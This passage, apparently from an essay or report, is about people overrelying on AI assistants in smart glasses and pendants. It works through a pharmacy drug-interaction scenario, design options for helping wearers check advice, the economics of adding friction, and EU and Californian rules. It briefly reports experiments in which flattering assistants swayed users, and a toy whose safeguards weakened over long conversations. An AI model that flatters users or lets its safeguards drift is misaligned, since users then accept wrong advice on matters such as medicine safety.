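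Limiting when an AI assistant is present mainly reduces how much advice a person gets, not the share of errors she misses. In the earlier hypothetical case, a wearer got 60 pieces of advice a day, 5% of them wrong, and caught 30% of the errors. If she wore the device only for certain tasks and got 15 pieces a day, at the same rates she would accept about 0.5 errors a day instead of 2.1. She would also lose about 43 correct answers a day. That is worthwhile if she would have managed most of those questions alone, but not for a blind wearer who uses the device to read.

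### Can she take these together?

A woman in a pharmacy asks the AI assistant in her glasses whether she can take a cough medicine with her usual tablets. The medicine contains a decongestant, which can raise blood pressure. Her tablets are for high blood pressure, but the assistant has no record of what they are.

If a wearer asks whether a medicine is safe, the glasses could answer immediately, perhaps that it is fine for most people. Quick, whispered answers helped participants in the LlamaPIE study, but those participants had just read the correct information. When González and colleagues played people spoken answers with nothing to support them, the listeners judged the answers little better than by guessing. An immediate answer would suit a question about the medicine's price better than a question about its safety.

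They could *ask a question back*, and here they have to, because no one can answer properly without knowing what the tablets are. Asking "What are your usual tablets called?" would make the answer more accurate, but evidence from Zheng and colleagues suggests it could also make her more likely to accept a wrong answer, for example if the camera had misread the box. A question such as "Does the leaflet mention blood pressure?" would instead lead her to check the evidence herself. The experiment by Danry and colleagues offers some support for this, though their AI made no mistakes.

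A *spoken warning* could be general or specific. The evidence for general warnings is weak. Bo and colleagues found that a disclaimer helped with only one of two kinds of task. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), written disclaimers did little good even among 52 mostly young, well-educated people, though the study measured only what they reported. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists a randomised trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail".

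A specific warning, such as "I couldn't read the second ingredient", is more useful because the wearer then knows what to check. But misplaced warnings would discourage the wearer from accepting correct answers, as misplaced hedges did in earlier experiments. A camera that misreads a label with high confidence would produce no warning.

Finally, the glasses could *send sources to her phone*. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), when ChatGPT's explanation of a claim was wrong, people who instead saw passages retrieved from other sources judged the claim correctly 54% of the time, compared with 49% for the baseline. That is a small advantage, and people have to open the sources to get it. Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues opened at least one source for fewer than half of the answers, although the sources were a click away on the same page. *AI Watchdog*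 cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. With a queue behind her, finding and checking a link on her phone may well take at least as much effort as doing the task herself.

When a wearer asks her smart glasses about tablets in a pharmacy, the easiest good source to check with is the pharmacist. The glasses could ask for the name of the tablets and then tell her, "This contains a decongestant, which can raise blood pressure. Check with the pharmacist before you buy it." She can compare that reason with the box, and asking the pharmacist takes a minute. Nobody appears to have tested giving a reason together with a quick check, and it would be tiresome if she had asked about a shampoo. If she were at home at midnight, with no pharmacist to ask, sending the leaflet to her phone would make more sense.

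### Would people buy a less careful device?

A company that adds steps forcing wearers to check the AI's answers may lose customers to one that doesn't. Buçinca and colleagues warn that people may resist such forcing, and people in the flattery experiments preferred the AI that took their side. If enough users switch to a product without these steps, adding them could increase the total number of accepted errors.

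Suppose that owners of a popular device accept an average of three errors a day, and that a forcing step cuts this to two. Owners of a rival device, which has no safeguards and a more flattering assistant, accept five. If 20% of the first company's customers switch to the rival, the average across all its original customers falls from three to 2.6. If 40% switch, it rises to 3.2. With these invented numbers, the step does harm overall once more than a third of customers leave.

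The objection is plausible, but there is little evidence on how many users would leave. In the meal experiment, people wanted to use the system often only slightly less with forcing (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and the difference could be due to chance. But they used it for about 15 minutes and might feel differently after a month. Switching is also harder for someone who has spent $299 on a device than for someone using a free app, although most wearers carry a phone with other chatbots on it.

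Companies can reduce the risk by adding friction only rarely. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision a lot. A device that asks its owner to think twice about medicines and large payments, but answers everything else directly, would annoy her much less, though it would still need to identify which questions are serious.

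### Rules for every maker

No law appears to require ordinary consumer wearables to help people check advice. Such a requirement would make it harder for careless companies to undercut careful ones.

The closest legal rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Trials of warnings suggest that awareness alone may not achieve much.

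"High-risk" covers listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products. Glasses that answer general questions don't normally qualify. A pendant that inferred emotions from its wearer's voice would probably qualify. Glasses sold to check whether medicines are safe together might too, since they could count as a medical device. The category depends largely on what the company sells the system for, so the woman in the pharmacy could have Article 14's protection with one pair of glasses but not with another that gives the same answer.

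Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the start of Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 50 of the Act covers ordinary assistants too. It requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless that is obvious, as it usually is to someone who has bought AI glasses.

American laws on companion chatbots are more likely to cover pendants. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, whether the user types or talks. The law exempts stand-alone voice assistants in speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. It very probably covers the Friend pendant, which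 has a fixed personality and remembers its owner. Whether it covers Meta's glasses is less clear, because the company sells the assistant for general help but some owners, like Daniel, talk to it as a companion.

SB 243 requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the company knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must by default remind the child at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. New York has a similar law, which requires reminders for adults too and allows spoken ones. It is unclear how to count three hours of conversation with a pendant that listens all day and speaks only occasionally.

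These laws may prevent serious harm, but they do little to encourage checking. Neither requires a companion to give sources, express doubt or correct its mistakes. Reminders that a companion is a machine may not help either, since AI labels didn't reduce the effect of flattery in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

In January 2026, the California senator who wrote SB 243 introduced SB 867, which would ban the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for four years to give regulators time to write safety standards. A new European toy safety regulation will require manufacturers to consider the risks digital toys pose to children's mental health, but it doesn't apply until August 2030.

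A temporary ban would remove the toys' good answers along with the bad ones. Such a ban is easier to justify for young children than for adults, because young children can't do much of the checking themselves and usually have a parent to ask instead. A narrower rule could require companies to test toys in long conversations before selling them, since Kumma's safeguards weakened as conversations went on.
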